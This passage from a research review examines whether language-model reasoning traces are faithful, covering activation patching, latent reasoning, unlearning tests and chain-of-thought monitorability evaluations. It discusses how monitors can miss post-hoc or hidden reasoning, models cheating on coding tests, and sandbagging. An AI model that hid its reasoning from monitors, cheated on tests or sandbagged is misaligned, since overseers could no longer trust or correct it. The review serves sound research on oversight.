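These results are weak evidence about real reasoning traces. The TruthfulQA prompts contain the words "Let's think step by step" but no reasoning, so there was no trace for the model to bypass. For StrategyQA, the researchers supplied facts and evidence from the dataset instead of text the tested model had written. The word problems contain worked solutions, but these normally end with the answer, so a high index may mean only that the model copies it.

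The patches are also questionable. The prompt without reasoning is shorter, so the same position holds unrelated words in the two runs or may not exist in one of them. Six of the eleven models also have an index above zero in the top layer. No later layer uses the activations that leave the top layer at trace positions, so replacing them should change nothing. The layer numbering may be off by one, or the program may be patching the last few tokens of the prompt, as it does when it cannot locate the trace.

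Even with a perfect patch, an index of zero in some layer would not show that a model ignores its trace. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that the model may already have moved the information elsewhere. If the activations at the words "Final answer" contain the result by layer 10, replacing the trace's activations at layer 20 will not remove it.

### Arithmetic worked out along the way

A much more controlled experiment suggests that models can compute as they write. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples showed the model how to copy the equations and solve them in order, writing B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6.

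To find out when the model's activations encoded each value, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a value from an activation. They trained one for every position and layer on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others. Before the trace began, the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B recovered B in 50.5% of cases and A in 17.9%. Once the model was writing, the best probes recovered B in 100% of cases and A in at least 97%. Eight other models showed the same pattern. When the researchers added an equation that was irrelevant to the answer, no probe recovered its value more than 44% of the time.

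Guessing a single digit would be right about 10% of the time, so the model did some of the work early. To see whether it used this early work, Kudo and colleagues patched in activations from a second problem with a different answer. They replaced the activations for one equation and four layers at a time, and counted a patch as successful if the model then gave the second problem's answer. A successful patch is stronger evidence than a fall in the original answer's probability, because damage alone would rarely produce the second problem's answer.

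Patches within the trace often succeeded, while patches within the question had little effect. Replacing the trace's copy of "B = 2 + 3" changed what Qwen2.5-7B wrote for B, but replacing the question's copy hardly did. The model relied mainly on its most recent statement of the information it needed. In other model families, the question had a weak effect on B as well.

The researchers call these traces faithful, which seems fair here because the written steps match both the order in which the values appear and the route by which they reach the answer. But the format encourages this result, because the model copies each equation into the trace just before solving it and so has little need to refer back to the question. A trace in ordinary language that mentions only some of the facts might give a different result.

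### Answers that probes can read early

On easier questions, probes can sometimes predict the answer before the model has written anything. Kudo and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Kyle Cox predicted the correct label on two-option tasks from the activation at the end of the prompt. This worked for some tasks, such as questions about sports, which a model can answer from memory. On a logical deduction task, which requires working something out, the probe did poorly, much as it did for arithmetic. Cox also altered the activation and let the model write freely from there, which tests whether the model's early state shapes the trace.

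Two other studies from 2025 found different kinds of advance information. Anum Afzal and colleagues used activations from before the trace to predict whether the model would succeed, and Ye and colleagues found that a model represents in advance which variables it will need. Neither result means that the model already has the answer. A probe could predict success just by detecting that a question is easy.

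Even when a probe can read the final answer early, the model may not rely on that early version. Kudo and colleagues found that probes could partly recover B from activations at the question, but patching those activations had little effect on Qwen's answer. To show that reasoning is post hoc, an experimenter would need to find the answer early and show that the later trace does not change it.

### Features shared by direct and reasoned answers

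Activations are hard to interpret because each number contributes to many things at once. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands, and many of these features have a recognisable meaning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such features in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* to compare a model's direct answers with the answers it gives after a trace.

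They took the activation at the answer position in both runs and found the features that were active in both. Then they subtracted those features from the direct run and measured the change in the answer's probability:

Δp = P(answer | original activation) − P(answer | activation without the shared features)

The experiments covered five models with up to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability far more than removing the same number of random features, which had almost no effect. The drop was close to that from removing the same number of the most strongly active features. The effect usually peaked in the middle to late layers, such as layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B on LogiQA. In Llama-3.1-8B, it could differ by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers.

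The amount of overlap between features poorly predicted their effect. Examples with above-average overlap had an above-average Δp 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Similar activations are therefore not enough to show that two answers have the same cause. Some shared features with a large effect had no counterpart in the words of the trace.

A large Δp is doubtful evidence of faithfulness, though Wang and colleagues treat it as such. They made their main intervention in the run without a trace, and they included only questions on which the direct and reasoned answers agree. On those questions the model can get the same answer without writing a trace. A large Δp shows that both answers rest on similar features, which is what one would expect if the model had settled on the answer before writing the trace. They also removed features from the run with a trace, again only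 at the answer position, and found similarly large effects. Neither intervention tests whether those features came from the trace.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Developers can also train models to carry out intermediate steps without writing them. Coconut, a 2024 method, feeds the model's last activation back in as the next input instead of the token it would have chosen. CODI, a related method, trains the model to imitate the activations of a teacher that reasons in words. These latent steps contain no text to read, reword or add errors to, so researchers mainly test what they do by intervening on the activations.

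Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied both methods in models with up to 4 billion parameters. They set one of six latent steps to zero and counted how often the answer changed. In several models, it changed about 10% to 20% of the time or more on grade-school word problems. On common-sense questions, the rate mostly stayed below 10%. Some steps mattered more than others, and larger models changed their answers less often.

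The researchers also made the models answer after each latent step. On common-sense questions, the models found nearly all their right answers within the first few steps, but on word problems the number solved often kept growing until the sixth. This measure counts a question as solved if any answer so far was right, so it cannot fall, and part of the growth may come from having more attempts.

Li, Bai and colleagues also disturbed one step and measured the effect on the answer at later steps. In models that reason in words, each step mainly affected the next one. The influence of latent steps often skipped several positions, and in Coconut early steps often affected the last one directly. If this holds more widely, written reasoning is easier to follow partly because influence passes from one step to the next. But they represented each written step by the activation at its last token, which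 may miss influence carried by the step's other tokens.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, found much less dependence on latent steps. They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on logic puzzles, using either written reasoning or five Coconut steps. Then they gave the models MMLU exam questions and swapped the reasoning between questions.

| Model | Written: accuracy before → after | Answers changed | Latent: accuracy before → after | Answers changed |
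|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

In a separate test, the researchers pushed the activations in a direction that made harmful requests look harmless to a probe. When they did this at the written reasoning, the output changed as intended for at least half of the requests in the two Llama models, but for only about 12% in the other two. At the latent steps, it never worked for more than 10% of requests.

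Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent steps are placeholders. The swap shows that their contents hardly affected accuracy on these questions, but the comparison with written reasoning is uneven. A written trace from another question may contain that question's answer, which the model can copy. The models had also learned to produce latent steps on logic puzzles, so the steps may not have been useful for general exam questions. Swapping them on the puzzles would have been a fairer test.

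Latent steps also had little effect in models that reason about images. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, replaced all the latent vectors in a model named Monet with the same fixed vector. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on one benchmark and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 on two others. In a second model, Mirage, accuracy fell sharply only when they set the vectors in one of its two versions close to zero, which made that version repeat itself.

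### Six ways to disturb a chess model

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) shows how much the choice of disturbance matters. Kshirsagar trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose chess moves using four latent steps, then improved it with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the model chose a legal move in 100 positions.

| Content of the four latent positions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
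|---|---|---|
| the model's own vectors | 48% | 58% |
| one average vector throughout | 48% | 58% |
| random noise of normal size | 48% | 60% |
| nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% |
| padding, to restore the length | 39% | 53% |
| zeros | 1% | 9% |

Replacing the contents of the latent steps with other nonzero vectors made almost no difference, but replacing them with zeros nearly stopped the model from playing. In a larger test on 1,000 positions after reinforcement learning, removing the latent steps reduced performance by a small but statistically significant amount, while replacing their contents with average vectors or noise still had no measurable effect. The model's own vectors were nearly identical for different boards, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so replacing them removed little information about the board.

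Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning helps mainly because training with it changed the weights. The results fit this, but the model could also have compensated for disturbed latent steps in its written analysis. Latent steps replaced only the first two of five sections of analysis, and the model still wrote the other three in words before choosing a move. It also matched a strong chess engine's top choice only 9% to 10% of the time, about as often as random legal moves would. A model that looked several moves ahead might depend more on its latent steps. Each version was also trained only once.

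Latent steps did matter in Switch, a mathematics model that Kshirsagar discusses. On problems that Switch had solved using latent steps, replacing them with random vectors of normal size lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, skipping them lowered it by 19 points, and replacing them with zeros lowered it from 100% to 33.3%. Because the test included only problems that Switch had solved, no change could raise accuracy, but the contents of the steps still seem to have had some influence.

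The evidence for CODI is less settled. One study found that its steps alternate between storing and computing, but a later one found the same pattern in control models without CODI's loop or its training schedule.

Latent steps seem to matter most in mathematics, where a model has to combine intermediate results, and least on questions it can answer without them. The same is broadly true of written traces. But part of the difference Li, Bai and colleagues found may come from the type of answer, since a small disturbance can change a number more easily than a choice among a few options.

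### Unfamiliar states and backup routes

The chess results illustrate a general problem with interventions on activations. A zero vector never occurs in normal use, so a collapse in performance may show only that the model cannot handle zeros. An experimenter who tried only zeros would have concluded that this model depended heavily on its latent steps. Li, Bai and colleagues used only zeros, so their rates of changed answers may be too high.

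Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention to a sentence has a similar drawback. The model normally has access to all the text so far, so cutting off part of it may disturb its predictions for reasons unrelated to the sentence's content. Activations from another real run are closer to what the model normally processes, but they can still clash with the surrounding text. The best safeguard is to predict a specific result in advance, as Kudo and colleagues did by checking for the second problem's answer.

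Backup routes cause the opposite error. Disturbing one copy of a number that the trace repeats, or switching off one of several heads that can do the same job, may change nothing. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long traces also give a model many chances to detect and correct errors, which may be why switching off 128 heads did not significantly reduce its accuracy. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model does not normally use the disturbed part.

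Disturbing several routes at once can reveal such backups, but it also moves the model further from its normal state. When the researchers switched off 512 heads, accuracy fell so much, even with control heads, that it was difficult to tell the loss of a particular function from general damage.

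## Changing the model's weights

Changing a trace or its activations doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps what it learned in training. If an experimenter deletes a fact from the trace, the model may still retrieve the fact from its weights and reach the same answer. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show whether it depended on the fact. To find out, the experimenter has to remove the fact from the weights too.

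*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) trains a model to forget one reasoning step at a time. One of its questions is whether the rapper Eminem would perform well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Llama-3-8B's trace starts with the statement that he is a skilled rapper, which doesn't necessarily make him good at mathematics. For a planted-error test, another model rewrote this sentence to call him a talented mathematician. Llama could still answer "no" after reading that, because its weights contain what it learned about Eminem, which unlearning is meant to remove.

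Tutek and colleagues call a trace parametrically faithful if it states knowledge from the model's parameters that the model uses to answer. Planting errors in a trace or truncating it instead measures what they call contextual faithfulness, which is close to the answer's causal dependence on the text.

### Unlearning one step

The test, Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps, works as follows:

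1. Have the model answer a question immediately, and then again after writing a trace. Keep the question only if the two answers agree.
2. Split the trace into sentences and choose one.
3. Train a copy of the model for five rounds to make that sentence less likely.
4. Ask the copy the original question and make it answer immediately, without a trace.
5. Return to the original model and repeat with the next sentence.

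The training changes only one matrix in each layer, in the part where earlier research suggests that models store facts. It also targets only content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers. When it targeted every word, the copies often lost the ability to write out reasoning at all.

The simplest way to unlearn a sentence is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training and pushes the sentence's probability down. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that this quickly ruins a model, because the push stays strong even after the probability is close to zero. They proposed a loss whose push weakens as the sentence becomes less likely. Let r be the probability that the copy gives the sentence, divided by the probability that the original model gives it. Then:

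- forgetting loss = (2/β) × ln(1 + r^β)
- strength of the push, compared with gradient ascent = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

Tutek and colleagues set the constant β to 0.1. At the start r is 1, so the update is as strong as in gradient ascent. If each of 20 tokens becomes about a third as likely, r falls to one in ten billion and the update is 0.18 times as strong as in gradient ascent.

A second term protects the model's other abilities. The researchers take four sentences from traces for other questions and penalise the copy if its predictions on them move away from the original model's:

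total loss = forgetting loss + KL(copy ‖ original) on the other sentences

A step counts as faithful if unlearning it changes the model's most likely answer, and a trace counts as faithful if it has at least one faithful step. The researchers also record how far the probability of the original answer falls, so they can rank the steps.

### How often the answers changed

Tutek and colleagues tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on about 230 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. The traces averaged six to nine sentences. The table shows the share of traces in which unlearning at least one step changed the answer, with the result of a planted-error test in brackets.

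| Model | ARC Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40% (16%) | 44% (18%) | 29% (30%) | 31% (32%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% (31%) | 69% (46%) | 65% (65%) | 71% (48%) |
| Mistral-7B | 40% (32%) | 60% (36%) | 45% (37%) | 48% (30%) |
| Phi-3-mini | 39% (28%) | 46% (38%) | 54% (52%) | 22% (50%) |

For single steps, the rate was between 8% and 32%.

Tutek and colleagues found that unlearning changed more answers than planted errors did in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and they conclude that tests on the text may underestimate faithfulness. But their planted-error test was probably weak. They replaced one sentence, then asked for an answer, apparently leaving the later sentences in place. If one of those sentences stated the answer, the model could copy it. In the original version by Lanham and colleagues, the model had to write the rest of the trace again.

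### Side effects

Training might also change an answer by damaging the model in general, so Tutek and colleagues checked each copy in three ways. Unlearning lowered the probability of the chosen sentence by 19% to 72% on average, depending on the model and dataset. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. On 20 other questions from the same dataset, 94.8% to 99.5% of answers stayed the same.

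Even small side effects add up, because one changed answer is enough for a whole trace to pass. For Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA, unlearning a step changed 4.3% of the unrelated answers. Traces averaged 8.5 steps, so if the steps were independent, accidental changes at that rate would make 1 − 0.957^8.5 ≈ 31% of traces pass, which is the same as the rate in the table. The real share of accidental passes is probably lower, because side effects tend to affect the same uncertain questions repeatedly.

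Comparing single steps avoids this problem. For the same model and dataset, unlearning a step changed the answer to its own question 14.3% of the time, more than three times the rate for unrelated questions. The ratio was at least three for every model and dataset. This is good evidence that unlearning usually affects something relevant to the question. However, the side effects may be larger than they look, because the researchers averaged them over all five rounds of training.

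It is harder to tell whether the fact in the sentence is what affects the answer. Unlearning that Eminem is a rapper could disturb everything the model associates with his name. A stricter control would unlearn a true sentence about Eminem that is not in the trace, such as one saying where he was born, and check whether the answer changes just as often. Results are also hard to interpret when the unlearned sentence states the answer. In one published example, unlearning such a sentence made the original answer less likely, but possibly only because the training made the answer's own words less likely.

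The results also depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. The table shows trials with Llama-3-8B on 30 StrategyQA questions.

| Learning rate | Fall in the sentence's probability | Unrelated answers unchanged | Traces with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 4.6% | 99.2% | 6.7% |
| 0.000005 | 16.0% | 98.2% | 10.0% |
| 0.00001 | 39.4% | 94.8% | 33.3% |
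| 0.00003 | 69.5% | 78.9% | 86.7% |
| 0.0001 | 80.6% | 59.5% | 96.7% |

For each model and dataset, Tutek and colleagues chose the learning rate that lowered the sentence's probability the most while leaving about 95% of unrelated answers unchanged. This rule is sensible, but it means that a score of 31% depends on both the trace and the training setting. Across all their trials, the fall in the sentence's probability correlated at about 0.93 with the share of changed answers. They take this as a sign that the traces are generally faithful. However, stronger unlearning also changed many more unrelated answers, so a good part of this correlation would probably appear even if the traces were irrelevant.

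A follow-up, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason for caution. It applied the test to LogiQA, where the question supplies the facts. One question gives rules about which staff a college will send abroad, such as that if Liu goes, Zhou goes too. A model has no stored knowledge of these people to forget, yet unlearning a step changed the answer 51% of the time for Gemma-3-4B, 39% for Qwen2.5-7B and 22% for Llama-3.1-8B. On OpenBookQA, which relies much more on stored facts, the figures were 21%, 14% and 22%. Unlearning most likely disturbed how the models handle this kind of text or inference. The models were also less accurate on LogiQA, so their answers may have been easier to change.

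### Passing this test and failing truncation

Suppose Llama answers "no" to the Eminem question whether its trace is complete, cut short or left out. The reasoning would then count as post-hoc under early answering. But if the researchers make the model unlearn the trace's first sentence, and it then answers "yes" because it no longer connects Eminem with rap, the same trace passes the unlearning test.

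These results are compatible. The written text did not cause the answer, but it named a fact that the answer depended on. A pass is therefore evidence that part of the trace is faithful, but not that the answer causally depends on the text.

Such cases are common because the test requires the model to give the same answer with and without a trace. Tutek and colleagues introduced this requirement because they could not otherwise reasonably assume that the model reasons the same way in both conditions. But it restricts the test to questions on which the trace did not change the answer. This would usually exclude problems that a model can solve only by writing out the steps, such as multiplying 0.24 by 0.3 in the question about the Huhulians.

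Another reason the test suits mathematics and code poorly is that the same numbers and operators occur in many different problems, as Sun and colleagues point out. Making a model less likely to write "0.24" doesn't reliably remove the knowledge behind one calculation, and it may disrupt others.

A trace can also pass the test without being complete. It needs only one faithful step to pass, and the researchers can unlearn only what the trace states. A trace could therefore pass even if the model's answer also depended on a professor's hint that the trace never mentions. This is why Zaman and Srivastava used the test to challenge conclusions based on unmentioned hints.

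A failure is also ambiguous, because the training may have failed to remove the intended knowledge, the model may have had another way to reach the answer, or the trace may have been unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore describe the share of passing traces as a lower bound on faithfulness. But some answers probably changed because of side effects rather than the loss of the intended knowledge, so the share may not be a true lower bound.

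### Traces written after unlearning

If unlearning affects only the immediate answer, the altered model might still write out the old reasoning. In one OpenBookQA example, a single round of unlearning moved all of Llama-3-8B's probability from its original answer to two others. The new trace it then generated contained arguments against its original answer.

To see how common this was, Tutek and colleagues selected cases in which the altered model had changed its answer both with and without a trace. GPT-4o mini labeled the old and new traces as supporting different answers in 67% to 94% of these cases, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers take this as evidence that unlearning has a deep effect, but they had selected cases where the model chose a new answer after its new trace, so most of those traces would be expected to support that answer. The same percentage calculated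 across all unlearned steps would be more informative.

The new traces could also show whether the knowledge is gone. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy after applying three other unlearning methods, so such methods often hide knowledge without removing it. Hiding it may be enough to change an immediate answer, but if the answer stays the same, the model may still have access to the knowledge by another route. A language model could help check for this by scoring each new trace from 0 to 1 for how far it restates or hints at the forgotten fact, as in *CiPO* (2026), which describes a method for making reasoning models forget.

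### Important steps and plausible steps

Tutek and colleagues also tested whether people can recognise which steps matter to the model's answer. Fifteen volunteers, all graduate students familiar with language technology, rated 100 steps from 1 to 5 for how well they supported the answer. The ratings had a correlation of 0.15 with the fall in the answer's probability after the model unlearned the step. Leaving out steps whose unlearning made the answer more likely raised the correlation to 0.27, which still accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

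Each step had only one rater, so inconsistent ratings may have lowered the correlation. The volunteers also judged how well a step supports the answer, which isn't quite the same as how much the model relied on it. A general principle may fully support an answer even if the model used a more specific fact. Still, the correlation is too weak for readers to assume that the most convincing sentence in a trace states the knowledge the model used.

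### Other changes to the weights

Few other experiments change a model's weights to test its reasoning traces, and none described here tests a particular step. Most change the whole model and then check its traces or explanations with other methods.

Sun and colleagues trained models to do better on the unlearning test. They sampled 40 traces per question and trained the model to prefer the trace with the largest share of faithful steps over the one with the smallest. On OpenBookQA, the average share of faithful steps rose from 14% to 22% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22% to 30% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 21% to 23% for Gemma-3-4B. On LogiQA, the gains were three percentage points or less. Among the traces whose scores improved most, some relied more openly on the fact supplied with the question, while others had hardly changed.

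Earlier attempts to train for faithfulness gave mixed results. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that some ways of choosing training examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo's traces more faithful on algebra and logic questions but made Llama-3-8B's less faithful than a baseline. On TruthfulQA, training improved faithfulness but reduced accuracy by about 20%.

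Developers also change weights to make models cheaper to run. Quantization stores each weight less precisely. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) tested three quantization methods on six models and found that the models' explanations generally became modestly less faithful, with smaller drops in larger models. The models were explaining their own answers, so the result may not apply to long reasoning traces. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removed whole attention layers, but measured which input words mattered to the answer rather than what the models wrote.

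No one seems to have measured how adding random noise to the weights affects traces. Such experiments would be a useful control for unlearning. If random changes of the same size altered the answer nearly as often as unlearning does, the content of the unlearned sentence could not explain much of the effect.

### Checking the tests with edited facts

Researchers can also edit a model's knowledge to create cases where they know which explanation is faithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) gives the example of the question "Is Rihanna a singer?" One copy of a model is edited to treat her as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons, so "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second. A good test should give the faithful explanation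 the higher score, which guessing would do half the time.

Most tests did little better than guessing. On simple facts, early answering identified the faithful explanation 75% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B but only 42% for Gemma-2-9B. On questions that needed several facts, no test was significantly better than chance. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, doing better than chance in five of eight comparisons.

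The main experiments put the edited facts in the prompt, which is easier than changing the weights. When the researchers edited Qwen's weights instead, the scores were lower but followed a similar pattern. Some edits failed, especially on analogies, which makes low scores there hard to interpret. The comparison did not include the unlearning test. Running that test on models with edited facts would show whether the test distinguishes a fact the model uses from a related one it doesn't.

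### Cost and larger models

Unlearning is slow because every step needs its own training run. Sun and colleagues report an average of 20 minutes per question on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 0.04 seconds for early answering. Tutek and colleagues needed 16 to 20 hours for each model and dataset. Zaman and Srivastava needed more than a week for some runs. They ran several other tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, but used unlearning only on three models with up to 8 billion.

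None of these studies applied the test to a frontier model. When a model's weights are private, only its developer can run the test. At the speed Tutek and colleagues report, about 36 seconds per step, unlearning every sentence of a 144-sentence trace would take nearly an hour and a half even for a small model. Reasoning models would also need a new scoring rule, because if each step had an independent 3% chance of changing the answer by accident, about 99% of traces that long would pass.

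## How much a reader can learn from the trace

Someone monitoring a model usually gets one finished trace and can't rerun the model, edit a sentence or change the weights. The trace's value to them is how much better they can predict or explain the model's behaviour with it than without it.

### Information about the answer

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. For a question Q, trace C and answer A, it is:

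I(A; C | Q) = average of ln( p(A | Q, C) / p(A | Q) )

The average is over the traces and answers the model produces for the question. The result is zero if reading the trace never changes what a reader should expect, and it can't exceed the reader's uncertainty before reading.

Take a yes-or-no question that a model answers with "yes" half the time. After half of its traces it says "yes" 90% of the time, and after the other half only 10% of the time. A reader who knows the model well but sees only the question will guess right 50% of the time, and one who also sees the trace will be right 90% of the time. The mutual information is:

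0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

A trace that always revealed the answer would give ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, the most possible here.

Mutual information between the trace and the answer can be high even if the reasoning did not cause the answer. Across many questions, trace and answer may agree only because both depend on the question. Holding the question fixed rules this out, because runs then differ only in the text the model samples. But the model might still pick "yes" or "no" at random as its first word, invent reasons to match, and copy that word as the answer. So for a fixed question, mutual information shows that something in the text affects the answer, but not that the reasoning does.

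Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, also point out that a post-hoc explanation can be informative. They then ask what a monitor needs. Let Y be the property it looks for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The trace can raise the accuracy of even a perfect monitor by at most:

√(2 × I(Y; C | Q))

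This limit is loose. If Y is the answer in the example above, the limit allows a gain of 86 percentage points, but the real gain is 40. The limit is most useful when it is zero, because then no monitor can benefit from the trace. Information about the output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, since a trace could reveal which algorithm a program will use and nothing about whether the program cheats.

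Real monitors do worse than perfect ones for two reasons. A monitor may wrongly predict what the model will do after writing a given trace, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. It may also predict the output correctly but fail to recognise it as cheating, which they call elicitation error. Using the model as its own monitor removes the information gap, which could help if the model used encoded reasoning.

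### Judged and measured importance

Steps of a trace that look about equally important to a reader can differ greatly in their effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives an example from a geometry problem in which the model writes "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and later "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". Rollouts showed that the earlier sentence had no effect on the chance of reaching the model's final answer, while the later one raised it from about 52% to 94%.

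The researchers used such rollouts to test whether language models can recognise important steps from the text alone. They called a step consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the trace's final answer by more than ten percentage points, with at least 95% confidence. Only about 2% of steps were consequential in traces that Qwen3-1.7B wrote for mathematics problems with its thinking mode off. Four judge models with up to 32 billion parameters then rated every step from −1 to 1.

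The judges' score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a judge ranks most of the consequential steps above the others. Random ranking scores about 0.02 here. Even a perfect judge would score below 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. To estimate the best achievable score, the researchers used half of the rollouts to predict the labels derived from the other half, and these predictions scored between 0.5 and 0.65. The best judge beat random ranking, but it scored a ninth of this ceiling on problems from the main datasets and a sixth on problems from another contest.

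Fine-tuning four "critics" to predict the rollout results from the text helped much more on traces that ended in a wrong answer than on traces that ended correctly. The critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 on the wrong traces, about half of the ceiling, and 0.065 to 0.10 on the correct ones, 10% to 20% of the ceiling. Among the 0.5% of steps that a critic ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in the wrong traces but only 8% to 16% in the correct ones.

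This difference may arise partly because the model often makes up a wrong answer at the very end, so a critic can learn that steps stating an answer tend to be important. In a correct solution, the decisive step may look like any other valid step. Its importance depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which a single trace doesn't show.

A critic built on a 27-billion-parameter model did no better than one built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, though a frontier model might judge better than these judges did. People also find the task hard. The volunteers' ratings correlated only weakly with the unlearning results of Tutek and colleagues.

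A reader who can't pick out the important steps may still find the trace useful. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, counts a trace as legible if a weaker model can successfully continue from part of it. The weaker model doesn't have to judge which steps are important.

### When the prompt already settles the answer

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also tested how a hint affects a trace. Qwen3-1.7B, this time with thinking on, judged 100 personal dilemmas in which most people thought the author was in the wrong. A hint that the author was not in the wrong raised the share of answers agreeing with the hint from 37% to 95% and lowered the share of traces with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%.

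When the answer is this predictable from the prompt, the trace can't add much information about it. On a two-way question with a 95/5 split, the most it can add is 0.20 nats, compared with 0.66 for a 63/37 split. But a monitor may still want to know why the model answered as it did. A trace that mentions the hint would be very useful for that, though measuring this usefulness requires a different test.

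### Asking a monitor what changed the behaviour

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduces 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind them, appeared in December 2025 and divides them into three types:

- Intervention evaluations change the prompt or environment, for instance by adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can detect that the change influenced the model.
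- Process evaluations use problems with few valid solutions and ask whether a monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations ask whether a monitor can recognise a property of the output, such as cheating on a coding task.

In an intervention evaluation, the model attempts each problem many times with the change and many times without it. Let p₁ and p₀ be the rates of the target behaviour, such as choosing the hinted option, with and without the change. A monitor reads the traces and flags those that contain evidence of the change's influence. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, set out the score as follows:

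- total effect = p₁ − p₀
- R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁
- sensitivity = min(1, F ÷ R), where F is the share of runs that the monitor flags among those with both the change and the target behaviour
- g-mean² = sensitivity × √(specificity with the change × specificity without it)

Specificity is the share of runs without the target behaviour that the monitor leaves unflagged.

Suppose a hint raises the rate of one option from 20% to 50%. In 100 runs with the hint, the model chooses that option 50 times. It would have done so about 20 times anyway, so the hint must have caused at least 30 of the 50 choices, but nobody can tell which ones. The monitor's sensitivity is therefore counted as 100% if it flags any 30 of the 50. If it flags 24, its sensitivity is 24 ÷ 30 = 80%. If both specificities are 90%, g-mean² is then 0.72.

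This is generous to the monitor. Its 24 flags might all be on choices that the hint caused, but 20 of them might be on the other choices, which would leave only 4 correct detections out of 30. The true detection rate could be anywhere from 13% to 80%, and running the model more often would not narrow that range. Fu and colleagues prove that the standard sensitivity is the upper end of the range, and they add a formula for the lower end:

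lower bound = max(0, (F + R − 1) ÷ R)

Rates near the lower end are quite possible, because a model might mention that the hint agrees with its choice when it would have chosen that option anyway, and not mention the hint when it changed the choice. The two bounds are equal when the behaviour never occurs without the change, so tests with that property are the easiest to interpret.

### Effects that are only noise

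Chance can distort the score too. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the original procedure kept every problem on which the measured effect was above zero. If a hint has no real effect, the measured effect will still be positive about half the time. On those problems, the monitor rightly finds no sign of influence, but the procedure counts this as a failure.

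In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released a correction:

1. Run the model 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and randomly assign 60% of the runs in each condition to a selection set.
2. Keep the problem only if the effect in the selection set is more than 1.96 times its standard error.
3. Calculate the score from the remaining 40% of the runs, provided that the effect is positive there as well.

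Scoring uses separate runs because a problem may pass the selection step by luck, and reusing the same runs would then inflate the result. OpenAI reports no score if fewer than 10% of the problems show a detectable effect.

With 18 runs per condition in the selection set, a real increase from 20% to 50% would pass the filter only about half the time, because the standard error is about 15 points. Scores therefore mostly describe problems on which the change had a large effect. Those problems differ between models, which makes the models harder to compare.

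In a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), g-mean² had seemed to drop late in a training run, but the correction reversed this finding. By then the effect of the intervention had fallen towards zero, and many of the model's wrong answers were not the ones the intervention suggested. The model was apparently making mistakes, so there was no sandbagging for the monitor to find. After about training step 600, too few problems pass the filter to report a score.

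Another developer now uses the same procedure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a model called Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size, and finds that the two models perform equally well on the process evaluations.

### Trace length and the decline in GPT-6 Astra

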